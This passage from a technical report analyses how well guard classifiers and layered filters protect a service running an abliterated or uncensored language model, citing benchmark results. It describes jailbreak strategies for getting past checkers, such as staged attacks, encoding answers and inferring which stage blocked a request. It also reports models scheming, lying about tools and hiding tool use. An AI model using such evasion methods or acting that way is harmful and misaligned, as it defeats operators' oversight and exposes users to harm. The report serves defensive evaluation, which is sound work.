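where b is the model's usual rate of harmful answers and b′ is its rate after advice. Suppose the checker flags 90 percent of harmful requests and the model always complies when it gets no advice. Blocking lets 10 percent through. If advice cuts compliance to 5 percent, as it might in a well-aligned model, the total is 14.5 percent, which may be a fair price for fewer refusals. If an unaligned model still complies 90 percent of the time after advice, the total is 91 percent, and the checker has achieved almost nothing.

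The same formula works for rewriting and steering, with b′ as the share of flagged requests that still end in a harmful answer after the intervention. Here b′ depends mainly on the corrector or the steering method, so it can be low even when the model never refuses. But a corrector works on a harmful answer that already exists on the operator's machines. The wrapper therefore has to withhold the answer if the corrector crashes, and the operator has to protect any logs that contain the uncorrected version.

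The wrapper can block requests that the checker scores high, because correcting the answers would seldom leave anything useful. It can correct the answers to requests in the uncertain middle, where blocking would cause most of the false refusals. The final text would still need to be checked, because a corrector or a steered model may not remove the harm.

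## What is lost when the model behind never refuses

The cost of removing refusals follows from the product a × b × c in the first section. With only an input checker, it has two factors:

harm rate = P(checker passes the request) × P(model answers it, given that the checker passed it)

Suppose the checker misses 9 of every 100 harmful requests. An aligned model that answers a fifth of those produces 1.8 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests. An unaligned model that answers all of them produces 9, five times as many. To get back to 1.8 with the unaligned model, the operator would need a checker that misses only 1.8 in 100. The absolute difference shrinks as the checker improves. If the checker misses 1 in 100, the aligned model produces 0.2 harmful answers and the unaligned model produces 1.

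Real unaligned models don't answer every harmful request, so less is lost than if they never refused. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that abliteration raised attack success on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, from 14.5 to 55.5 percent. If those rates also held for the 9 requests that the checker missed, the original model would produce about 1.3 harmful answers and the abliterated one about 5.

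### When the same requests fool both layers

The second probability in the formula covers only the requests that the checker missed, so it matters whether the model and the checker tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose a model answers 20 of every 100 harmful requests and the checker misses 9. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 1.8 requests get past both on average. But if all 9 are among the 20 that the model answers, all 9 get through, and refusal training adds no protection.

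The checker and the model would likely miss some of the same harmful requests, because both are language models, often trained on similar examples of such requests. A story that hides the purpose of a request from one may hide it from the other.

In *SoK*, a systematic survey of guards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) show how large the overlap can be. They ran 13 guard configurations in front of two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the less well aligned Vicuna-13B. One test used the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts for both models, taken from those people had shared online. Llama Guard, reading only the request, let 56.3 percent of them through. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harm score on a five-point scale.

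| Harmful answers | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 7.8% | 47.4% |
| With Llama Guard, if failures were unrelated | 4.4% | 26.7% |
| With Llama Guard, observed | 6.2% | 19.4% |

Vicuna gave six times as many harmful answers as Llama-3 without a guard, but only three times as many with Llama Guard in front. The guard passed 79 percent of the prompts that drew harmful answers from Llama-3 but only 41 percent of those that drew them from Vicuna. Llama-3 probably answered mainly well-disguised requests, which the guard also tends to miss, while Vicuna also answered blunt ones that the guard could catch. Multiplying each model's harmful-answer rate by a separately measured miss rate for the guard would have overstated the benefit of the better-aligned model by about a factor of two.

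Stronger guards let even fewer prompts reach the model. WildGuard let through 3.3 percent of the same prompts, and Llama-3 gave harmful answers in 0.4 percent of cases and Vicuna in 0.7 percent. GuardReasoner let through 0.9 percent, and neither model gave a harmful answer. But these prompts were public. On 315 harmful requests in Bengali, GuardReasoner let through 34.9 percent, and Vicuna gave harmful answers in 5.7 percent of cases and Llama-3 in 2.9 percent.

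Adding safeguards that do not block requests may contribute very little. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks written in fluent language succeeded 74 percent of the time against an undefended model, and an 8-billion-parameter guard reduced that to 3 percent. Five of the six non-blocking safeguards in the study left attack success within the margin of error of the undefended rate.

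### One wrapper in front of two models

*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) comes closest to measuring the loss directly. It puts the same wrapper in front of an uncensored model, Dolphin 2.9, and an aligned one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Hartford and colleagues fine-tuned Dolphin 2.9 from Llama 3 8B, so it is not an abliterated model.

People often hide a harmful request in a story, a research purpose or a claim of good intentions. To detect this, SRD-GUARD uses a separate model to write five versions of each request that state the underlying task more directly, without adding new aims or softening harmful ones. If the framing was only a disguise, the rewrites should look more dangerous than the original.

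Four small chat models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the wrapper averages the four scores for each text. It blocks the request if the original or any rewrite averages 6 or more. If all six texts average below 3, the original goes to the model unchanged. For everything in between, the wrapper calculates

Δ = average score of the five rewrites − score of the original

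If Δ is positive, the wrapper sends the model the highest-scoring rewrite with a safety warning. Otherwise it sends the original with a warning.

Wang, Wan and Wang applied three published jailbreak methods to 300 harmful prompts and measured false refusals on 300 harmless prompts that sound alarming.

| | Dolphin (uncensored) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (aligned) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, average | 91.44% | 100% |
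| Attacks stopped, by method | 85.00% to 98.33% | 100% for all three |
| False refusals | 8% | 12% |
| Attacks stopped without the rewrites | 50.66% | 64.52% |

About 8.6 percent of attacks succeeded against the uncensored model and none against the aligned one, but the uncensored model's false refusal rate was 4 percentage points lower. The wrapper added only about 2 points to either model's rate. The rest of the false refusals came from the models themselves. Even Dolphin, the uncensored model, refused nearly 6 percent of the harmless prompts without the wrapper.

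Intention Analysis, a rival method in which the system identifies a request's purpose before answering, showed a similar gap. It stopped an average of 84.6 percent of attacks on Dolphin and 98.7 percent on DeepSeek, but its false refusal rates were 46 percent on Dolphin and 38 percent on DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's perfect result depended on both the wrapper and the model's own refusals. Without the wrapper, DeepSeek stopped between 47.5 and 85.2 percent of attacks, depending on the method. If it had answered the same share of the attacks that got past the wrapper as it did without the wrapper, between 1 and 5 percent of all attacks would have succeeded. None did, which suggests that the wrapper also made DeepSeek more likely to refuse.

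### What happens to an uncertain request

The wrapper could do that because of how it routes requests. Suppose the original request scores 3.5 and its rewrites score 4.2, 4.6, 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8. None reaches 6, so the wrapper doesn't block the request. The rewrites average 5.0, so Δ is 1.5, and the wrapper forwards the version that scored 5.8.

Sending the most dangerous version makes sense for an aligned model, because Wang, Wan and Wang found that the target is more likely to recognise and reject a harmful request when it gets the highest-scoring version. An unaligned model gets the same help understanding the request but has little or no training to reject it. Removing the disguise may even make a harmful answer more useful, because the model no longer has to work out what the user wants. The only remaining obstacle is the warning, which a model without refusals may ignore.

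Wang, Wan and Wang write that SRD-GUARD can identify nearly 93 percent of attacks but doesn't block them all, mainly to avoid false refusals, and they credit the refusals of aligned models for the 100 percent result. When they removed the decision step, the share of attacks stopped was nearly the same on both targets, at 79.3 percent on Dolphin and 79.5 percent on DeepSeek. That fits the idea that DeepSeek's advantage came largely from how the wrapper presented uncertain requests to it.

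An operator would benefit most from knowing how many attacks each target received and how it responded to them. The paper gives blocking rates for only two of the three attack methods. Its report that the wrapper blocked every UniAttack attack is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which 9 percent of those attacks succeeded against Dolphin. The 100 percent figure may describe a version with a single scorer, which did stop them all.

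This routing is therefore unsuitable for an unaligned model without changes. The operator could block every request in the uncertain range, but this would cause more false refusals. Alternatively, a separate aligned model could answer those requests, so that the unaligned model handles only requests the wrapper classifies as safe. That would restore the second layer where the checker's confidence is lowest, but it would also bring back some of the aligned model's refusals. SRD-GUARD's evaluation includes neither arrangement.

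The comparison has other limits. The three attack methods were fixed and not adapted to the wrapper. With 300 prompts per method, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1 percent. The targets also differ in much more than alignment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is far newer and more capable than Dolphin, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote the rewrites. A more capable model can be less safe behind the wrapper. Without the rewrites, the wrapper stopped 63 percent of encoded-text attacks on Dolphin but only 54 percent on DeepSeek, possibly because Dolphin could not decode the requests well enough to answer them.

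The results also seem sensitive to the settings. In a test on Dolphin with encoded requests, adding a fifth scorer cut the share of attacks stopped from 85 to 66 percent and raised false refusals from 8 to 32 percent. Because the team compared settings on an attack that also appears in the main results, performance will probably be somewhat worse elsewhere. The wrapper also uses a lot of compute, with 24 scoring runs for every request on top of the rewriting.

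### Guards that depend on the model's own refusals

Some guards are much less useful when the model behind them is poorly aligned, because they measure how that model responds to a request. Two such guards in the *SoK* comparison use gradients, which describe how a model's output would change if its weights or input changed slightly. GradSafe looks at the parts of the model most involved in safety and checks whether a request produces gradients there similar to those of known unsafe requests. Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when the request is varied slightly. GuardReasoner, by contrast, is a separate model that reasons about the text before labelling it.

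Wang, Ji and colleagues averaged the results over nine kinds of attack:

| Guard | Attacks past the guard, Llama-3 | Attacks past the guard, Vicuna | Harmful answers, Llama-3 | Harmful answers, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| GradSafe | 64.0% | 99.5% | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Gradient Cuff | 26.9% | 57.2% | 14.8% | 41.1% |
| GuardReasoner on the request | 28.0% | 27.4% | 13.5% | 15.6% |
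| GuardReasoner on the answer | 14.1% | 19.2% | 14.1% | 19.2% |

GradSafe let almost everything through on Vicuna. GuardReasoner, which reads the request, let through about the same share of attacks for both models and narrowed the difference between them in harmful answers from 41 points to 2. This is the best evidence that an operator with a good external guard loses little by using a less aligned model. A linear probe trained on the unaligned model can also avoid the weakness of the gradient methods.

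The averages combine very different results, though. One attack, which adapts over several turns of conversation, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against both models despite GuardReasoner. With that attack excluded, the guard on the request held harmful answers to about 4 percent for Llama-3 and 6 percent for Vicuna. GuardReasoner's check on the answer did badly against one automated attack that keeps mutating its prompts, letting through harmful answers to 48 percent of attacks on Vicuna, compared with 5 percent on Llama-3. The prompts differed because the attacker faced a different model each time, but the result should still concern an operator who relies on an output check.

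Vicuna is also only a partial stand-in for an unaligned model. Even without a guard, more than half of the prompts shared online failed to get a fully harmful answer from it. Wang, Ji and colleagues did not test an abliterated model.

Another defence, SmoothLLM, has no trained judge. It sends the model several randomly altered copies of a request and takes a vote on whether the responses are refusals. If the model never refuses, there are no refusals to count. SmoothLLM may also make a weakly aligned model less safe. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that it raised the number of successful attacks on Phi-4-14b from 24 to 38 out of 100, while strongly aligned models showed no comparable change. The suggested explanation is that the random changes disturb the wording that the model learned to refuse, so a borderline model answers instead. The increase is only just statistically significant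 and is one of several comparisons, so it could be chance.

### Commercial filters in front of an aligned model

A test by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks shows how much a commercial service can depend on its model's refusals. In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, the company's Unit 42 research team compared the filters on three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025, using the same aligned model throughout and setting every filter to its strictest level. The harmful prompts were 123 jailbreaks that had worked on some model before.

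With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 requests. The platforms' output filters caught 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14 harmful answers, so 5, 1 and 6 reached the user. A model without refusals might have produced up to 123 harmful answers. If the filters had caught the same proportions of those, about 44, 9 and 53 would have reached the user. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the 14 requests that got past the model may also have been unusually hard for a filter to recognise. Still, the filters looked nearly adequate when they had only 14 harmful answers to catch.

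The input filters looked better than they were for the same reason. They missed 51, 11 and 9 of the prompts, but harmful answers followed in only 5 cases on the first platform and none on the others. (Another table in the report implies 58 misses on the first platform, not 51.)

Unit 42 also found that output filters almost never blocked harmless answers, and attributed this largely to the model's alignment. If the model wrote freely about violence or sex, the filters would have to judge more borderline text and could also block more harmless answers. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection for AI systems, and the filters may have changed since the test, which is more than a year old. The test is therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for how any platform performs now.

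### Harm that the checker has no rule for

The comparisons so far cover only requests that a checker is supposed to catch, but an operator can't list every kind of harm in advance. If the policy covers violence, fraud and self-harm but omits stalking, the checker may approve a request for help in secretly following a former partner. In that case, the first probability in the formula is close to 1, and the harm rate is about how often the model answers. A refusal-trained model might well decline the request anyway, and an operator who serves an unaligned model loses that second safeguard.

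Guards can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of harm even when their training data covers ordinary harm well. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training guards on conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then testing them on those failures. They trained their own guards because outsiders can't be sure what off-the-shelf guards were trained on. They set each guard's threshold to flag 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. The results below are for guards built on Gemma 2 9B. The last column adds two detectors that flag text unlike the training data, whether or not it looks harmful.

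| Failure | Guard alone | Guard with novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe content | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The paper's 38.8 percent average for the guard includes the familiar content. Across the seven unfamiliar failures, the average is 31.3 percent, or 39.2 percent with the detectors.

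Novelty detectors can flag harmless text because it is unusual. The version in the table flagged 97.8 percent of safe conversations that the team had translated into Swahili. A version with only one of the detectors flagged 98.4 percent, but adding 20 Swahili examples to that detector's data reduced that to 7.6 percent. An operator can therefore reduce such mistakes, but has to notice them first.

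Training guards on more kinds of failure did not reliably help them recognise a new one. Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven failures and tested them on the seventh. When the seventh was hidden tool use or scheming, these guards did much better than the combined verdicts of guards that had each seen one extra failure. For most of the other failures, the broader training made little difference. A commercial guard with broad training should do better than these, but its makers can't be sure that it will recognise a new kind of failure.

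Most of these failures have little to do with refusing. A model can lie about a tool or write insecure code while complying with a request, so ordinary refusal training might not prevent these failures. How much the operator loses depends on how the model became unaligned. Abliteration aims to remove only refusals, and the benchmark does not test whether it makes a model more deceptive. A model whose developer skipped alignment altogether may never have learned to report its mistakes honestly, and a guard that checks for violence and fraud won't make up for that.

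### Changes in judgement that no filter can see

Abliteration can also change how a model judges ordinary questions. In the stock-market experiment from the first section, Fafuła found that even in weeks when the market fell, the abliterated models predicted rises more often than the originals, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. All four models usually made the same prediction when asked again, so the abliterated ones were not simply more erratic.

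The models also had to write one sentence arguing against their own prediction. After abliteration, the frequency of words expressing uncertainty in these sentences fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Fafuła finalized the list of uncertainty words only after collecting the data, so this result is less secure than the shift towards predicting rises, which he had preregistered as a hypothesis.

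A content checker has no reason to block any of these answers, because neither predicting that a share will rise nor sounding confident breaks a rule. The bias appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions with those of the original model.

Abliteration can make a model worse at some tasks and better at others. In the court study, it lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 7.1 points, while three other general tests moved by at most one point. It also made summaries of criminal cases less sanitised. The original model toned down 12.3 percent of them and the abliterated one 3.7 percent. A manual check found that the original sometimes left out crucial details of the offence, so for a court the change is a gain in accuracy. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* and Fafuła's experiment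 both suggest that an operator should compare the abliterated model with the original on the service's ordinary work, including tasks that neither would refuse.

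## Attacks on the checker and the pipeline, and the repairs

Skilled attackers can get past these wrappers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. To get answers about biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness for one system, but over 7 hours and a new method for another released six months later. AISI credits the improvement to extra safety training, separate monitoring models and faster fixing of known jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't isolate what a checker adds.

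### How the attacker's task changes

When a refusal-trained model sits between two checkers, a single prompt has to pass the input checker, get the model to answer, and produce an answer that passes the output checker. These aims conflict because wording that overcomes the model's refusals may be flagged by a checker, while wording bland enough to pass may no longer get a useful answer. With an unaligned model, the attacker doesn't have to overcome refusals and only has to get past the checkers.

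An attacker can also ask the model to word a harmful answer so that an output checker is less likely to recognise it. A refusal-trained model may decline, but an unaligned model more or less follows this like any other instruction about style. Cunningham and colleagues found that an exchange checker is harder to fool in this way because it also reads the instruction.

*PRP* (2024) is old but remains the most direct test of guards in front of uncensored models. Its attacks on output guards in front of two uncensored models and the lightly trained Mistral 7B succeeded 77 to 99 percent of the time when the attacker could query or inspect the guard, and 53 to 85 percent when the attacker had no access to it. Most of the guards were aligned chat models prompted to judge answers, and one was Llama Guard. Without an attack, harmful requests succeeded much less often, 4 to 19 percent of the time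 behind the chat-model guards and 27 to 48 percent behind Llama Guard, compared with 57 to 99 percent with no guard.

The uncensored models were not easier targets. The same kind of attack, without access to the guard, succeeded 74 to 88 percent of the time against models that the study counted as aligned. Those models had 13 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the uncensored ones, and may have been better at following the attacker's instructions. The attacks on them also included a method for overcoming refusals. The comparison doesn't show that refusals are useless, but the claim that an unaligned model makes the attacker's job easier is supported more by reasoning than by measurement. The guards also date from 2023 and judged the answer without the request, so these rates are weak evidence about current checkers that judge both together.

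### The pipeline study

FAR.AI and UK AISI built an open copy of the layered defences that large developers use and then attacked it. In *STACK* (2026, first released in 2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the best checker was Gemma 2, a general chat model prompted with a few labelled examples, rather than a purpose-built guard. When Gemma 2 checked both requests and answers, three conventional attacks had a 0 percent success rate on ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. A staged attack designed for this kind of pipeline succeeded 71 percent of the time when the attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt, and 33 percent of the time when the attacker had prepared it on a different pipeline without access to the target.

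The team's own summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), gives reasons why commercial systems might perform better or worse than the ones tested. The team's checkers were probably much smaller than commercial ones and had none of the extensive training that Anthropic gives its classifiers. But the team let them block up to 15 percent of harmless requests, far more than would be practical. At that rate, the service with a million requests in the earlier example would turn away about 150,000 harmless ones.

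The zero result also depends on the kind of request. On StrongREJECT, a broader test with many questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, one conventional attack still succeeded by making questions look innocent. An operator whose policy covers fraud or harassment will see many such questions.

The model behind the checkers was Qwen3-14B, which has refusal training, so the staged attack had to overcome the model's refusals as well as the checkers. In the notation of the first section, 71 percent is a × b × c, where b is for an aligned model. If an unaligned model answered at least as often and the checkers passed the same share of text, the result would be 71 percent or more, but nobody has measured how much more. Without checkers, the staged attack did worse than the strongest conventional attack, which suggests that refusals caused some of its failures.

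The 0 percent figure is also less reassuring for an unaligned model, because the conventional attacks disguise or reword requests largely to overcome refusals.

### Hiding which stage blocked a request

Knowing which stage blocked a request lets an attacker work on each stage separately, as a click at each correct digit would let someone solve a combination lock one digit at a time. Suppose one in a thousand versions of a request gets past each of two independent checkers. An attacker who can't tell which checker blocked a request needs about a million tries to pass both, while one who can tell needs about 2,000. Adding a refusal-trained model with the same odds would raise the first number to a billion but the second only to 3,000. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers don't guess at random, but an operator without refusals has one fewer stage to multiply the tries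 an attacker needs.

The first repair is to give the same refusal message whatever blocked the request. This adds almost nothing to the operator's running costs, but honest users don't learn what to change. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), researchers could tell a guard's block from a model's own refusal with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, using response codes, timing and writing style. The repair is easier with an unaligned model, which seldom writes its own refusals, so the operator mainly has to make the checkers' refusals identical.

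Timing is harder to hide, because the input checker can block a request in a fraction of a second, while the output checker can block it only after the model has written something. The 2025 version of *STACK* recommends running every stage even after an earlier one has flagged the request. In the million-request example, that adds about 10,890 model runs, or 1 percent. But in those runs an unaligned model will write harmful answers that the wrapper has already decided to withhold, and the operator has to keep them out of logs. Delaying the refusal for about as long as an answer would take avoids this and needs no extra computing.

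Streaming creates a worse conflict, because if an answer starts to appear and then stops, the user knows that the output checker stopped it. To hide this, the wrapper has to hold back the whole answer until the check is done, which took about 12 seconds in the earlier example. A cascade also leaks information, because a request takes longer when it goes to the second checker. Running both checkers on every request would close this leak but lose the cascade's savings.

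McKenzie and colleagues did not report how much attack success falls when the only change is hiding which stage blocked a request. The fall from 71 to 33 percent doesn't measure this, because the attacker in the second case had no access to the target while preparing the attack. Even when the stage is hidden, an attacker can still tell that a request was blocked. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier, using only feedback on whether the system had flagged each attempt.

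### Accounts, traffic and whole conversations

Davies and colleagues note that the same attack sets off many flags while it searches, so they recommend monitoring traffic in batches as well as judging each exchange.

Rate limits and account bans can cut such a search short, but bans also hit honest users. Suppose an operator bans any account with five flags in its last 100 requests, and the checker wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests. If the errors were independent, about 0.34 percent of harmless accounts would reach five flags in a given 100 requests. But the errors aren't independent. A crime novelist will trigger the checker repeatedly, and such writers are among the customers for whom an operator removes refusals. Having a person review each case before a ban would spare some of them, but it takes staff time and requires someone to read private conversations.

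An attacker can also open several accounts. The operator can make this harder by verifying identities, though users who want privacy may dislike that. It can also look for patterns across accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested such monitoring against a different threat, people who copy a model by spreading their queries over many accounts. Versions of a detector that pooled queries by topic raised false alarms in 12 to 28 percent of weeks with no attack. Once calibrated to control false alarms, the detector caught only 20 percent of campaigns padded to resemble ordinary use. A search for a jailbreak should be easier to spot, because it produces flags and copying mostly doesn't.

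Monitoring a stream of prompts has helped against jailbreaks, but it required many extra interventions. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), one guard alone intercepted 682 of 1,729 successful attacks, and adding a monitor raised this to 915. The monitor added 3,043 interventions, and only about 8 in 100 of these stopped a successful attack. The test held out just ten sources of attacks, and the average gain could plausibly be from 4 to 16 percentage points.

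An operator of an open-weight model can also monitor activations across many requests. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes comparing the model's activations on current traffic with those on traffic known to be free of attacks. This is difficult because harmless requests heavily outnumber the attacker's. The method beat standard statistical tests on one collection of jailbreaks, but that does not establish that it works on a live service.

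The checker can read the whole conversation so far instead of only the latest exchange. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests by FAR.AI, because a user can spread harmful intent over several turns. They don't report how much it helps, but the need is clear from the attack that adapted over several turns and beat GuardReasoner more than 90 percent of the time.

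In a conversation of 20 equal turns, a checker that rereads the whole conversation at every turn reads 210 turns' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 20), while one that reads only the newest turn reads 20. Storing the checker's earlier computations avoids most of the rereading but takes memory. A longer history also gives the checker more harmless material to misread, so one dark passage in a story could lead it to block the ordinary questions that follow.

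### Keeping the checker private

Rate limits and bans work only if the attacker has to practise on the service. Someone with a copy of the checker can test wording offline, where the operator can't count flags or ban the account. If an operator downloads a popular guard and uses it unchanged, attackers can download the same guard and do this from the start.

Secrecy gives only limited protection, because wording that fools one checker often fools another. In the pipeline study, an attacker with no access to the target still succeeded 33 percent of the time, and *PRP*'s attacks transferred even more often to closed chat models used as guards.

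*STACK* therefore recommends making the checker meaningfully different from anything an attacker can get. The operator could fine-tune it on private data or start from a base model that nobody else has. Only fine-tuning is realistic for a small operator, who would need labelled examples and would have to keep the tuned weights private. Renting a closed model as the checker doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker may be able to rent the same model. *STACK* warns that public moderation services expose a checker in a similar way. A private checker also gets less scrutiny from outside researchers, so the operator has to pay for testing that users of an open guard might get free.

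### Checkers that fail in different ways

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Feng and colleagues compared combining similar guards with adding a different kind of detector. A guard built on Qwen2.5 7B caught 26.5 percent of jailbreaks excluded from its training data, while an ensemble of such guards used more computing and caught 24.2 percent. Adding a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, raised the figure to 35.5 percent. On Qwen2.5 32B, the same addition raised it from 32.0 to 50.5 percent. However, the perplexity detector risks false alarms like those in the Swahili test.

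The checker also needs to differ from the model behind it, but it must understand text at least as well as that model does. UK AISI warns that an attacker can converse with a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't read. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can read common encodings, structured data and text inside images. An operator can also block whatever the checker doesn't understand, which protects the service but shuts out people who write in less common languages.

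Another way to add variety is to monitor something other than the final answer. Timm and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's hidden reasoning, which may reveal that it is complying even if the answer is encoded. They also recommend probes on the model's activations, which they expect to be harder to evade in many cases than filters that read only text. An operator who runs the model can do both. Monitoring the reasoning is less certain to work, because their argument relies on a developer's ability to train the model so that users don't control how it reasons. An unaligned model that an operator downloads may not have had that training, so users may be able to dictate its reasoning as well as its answers.

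### Retraining on what got through

Even a good checker gets worse if nobody updates it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of real prompts from 2023. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. Retraining it every week, using its own verdicts as labels, cut misses from 4 to 0.3 percent while it flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless prompts. This repair needed human labels only for the first month's data.

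But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it. Training a checker on its own verdicts works when attacks change gradually. If an attack is entirely new, the checker labels it harmless and is then trained on that wrong label.

For those cases, they built a second system that tests what a suspicious prompt does. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches it to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This found some new attacks that the first detector had missed. An operator would need a separate refusal-trained model for this test, because an unaligned model tends to answer the harmful requests with or without the jailbreak. Even then, the test would miss wording that fools the checker but has no effect on refusals, which is the kind an attacker on this service would look for.

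People can instead confirm each failure before retraining. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor does this with a 1.7-billion-parameter guard. Staff confirm a new type of attack or harm and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Some of the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones, as in HaloGuard's training. A new version is ready in 16 to 24 hours and takes about 2 hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

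Several of the team work for Sangfor, and a threat counted as handled once the new version reached the company's own target on test examples, whether or not it could withstand an attacker who then adapted to it. The process also starts only after someone notices the failure. One automatic alert requires a cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations, so an attack that one person uses a few times could go unnoticed.

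Still, an operator whose safety rules are all in a small checker can fix a weakness by replacing the checker with a retrained one in a day, without having to retrain a large model as a developer who relies on refusals would.

Sustained work of this kind appears to protect against common attacks. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of widely available jailbreak techniques on four leading commercial models through normal access. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attribute the strongest resistance to more than a year of improving layered defences. However, they did not test attacks that adapt to the target, and these models, too, have refusal training.

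The work also has to cover each kind of harm separately. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher says jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for the biological requests its safeguards were meant to cover, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. An operator of an unaligned model who wants fraud or stalking requests to be as hard to get through as those biological requests has to build that resistance into the checker.

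## Limits that no filter can remove

Better checkers and monitoring make a wrapper harder to bypass, but several mathematical results imply that no improvement can make it perfect. How much these results matter to an operator depends on the assumptions behind them.

### What undecidability rules out

A checker that blocks malware has to judge what a program does, which can't always be determined from the program's text. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program will ever delete a user's files. If we add an instruction that deletes the files to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program deletes them only if the original finishes. The checker could therefore also determine whether the original finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist. Rice's theorem extends this result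 to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none have.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use Rice's theorem to show that if an operator forbids programs based on what they do, no checker can classify every program correctly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly proves that no guardrail between an AI agent and a computer can be both sound (blocking every dangerous program) and complete (blocking only dangerous ones).

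A guardrail can still be sound if it blocks every program it can't verify as safe. The theorem rules out a checker that makes no errors of either kind across all possible programs, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for a service's actual traffic. This caution can also block safe programs, however, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) asks what follows if the excluded possibilities are themselves needed for safety, as when a checker refuses someone who is testing their own defences.

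The argument applies even less to ordinary text. Whether an email impersonates a bank doesn't depend on whether some computation ever finishes. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that real inputs, outputs and memory are limited, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply. If the policy gives a right verdict for every text, a table of those verdicts would in principle be a perfect checker for texts of limited length. Nobody could build that table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 600 tokens, but the problem is still decidable.

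The second theorem does cover text of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any code the user chooses, that the user can decode it, and that the checker receives only the encoded answer, not the code. Any text could then be an encoding of a forbidden one, so a checker that must block forbidden content in every form has to allow either everything or nothing.

An unaligned model fits the first assumption better because it is less likely to refuse to use the encoding. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't cover a checker that reads the whole exchange, but they argue that judging instructions written as a program can still be undecidable.

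### A checker with less computing power than the model

Even when a perfect checker could exist, it might be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows in its main theorem that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests, there exist a model and a source of harmful requests such that no input checker running much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones. If such a checker passes nearly all the harmless requests, it must also pass nearly all the harmful ones.

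The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that are quick to set but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. Extra computers don't speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles but no proof that they are secure. The theorem also assumes that the checker has much less computing time than the model and can't inspect the model's weights while it runs. Under these conditions, a request can have a meaning that only the model has time to find.

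A model that never refuses fits this situation more easily. Only the model identifies what the user wants, and a refusal-trained model could then decline. Its refusal would act as a check with as much computing power as the model itself, whereas an unaligned model would go ahead with the request. This is an inference from Ball and colleagues' assumptions, since they don't compare models with and without refusals. It is consistent with their conclusion that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement.

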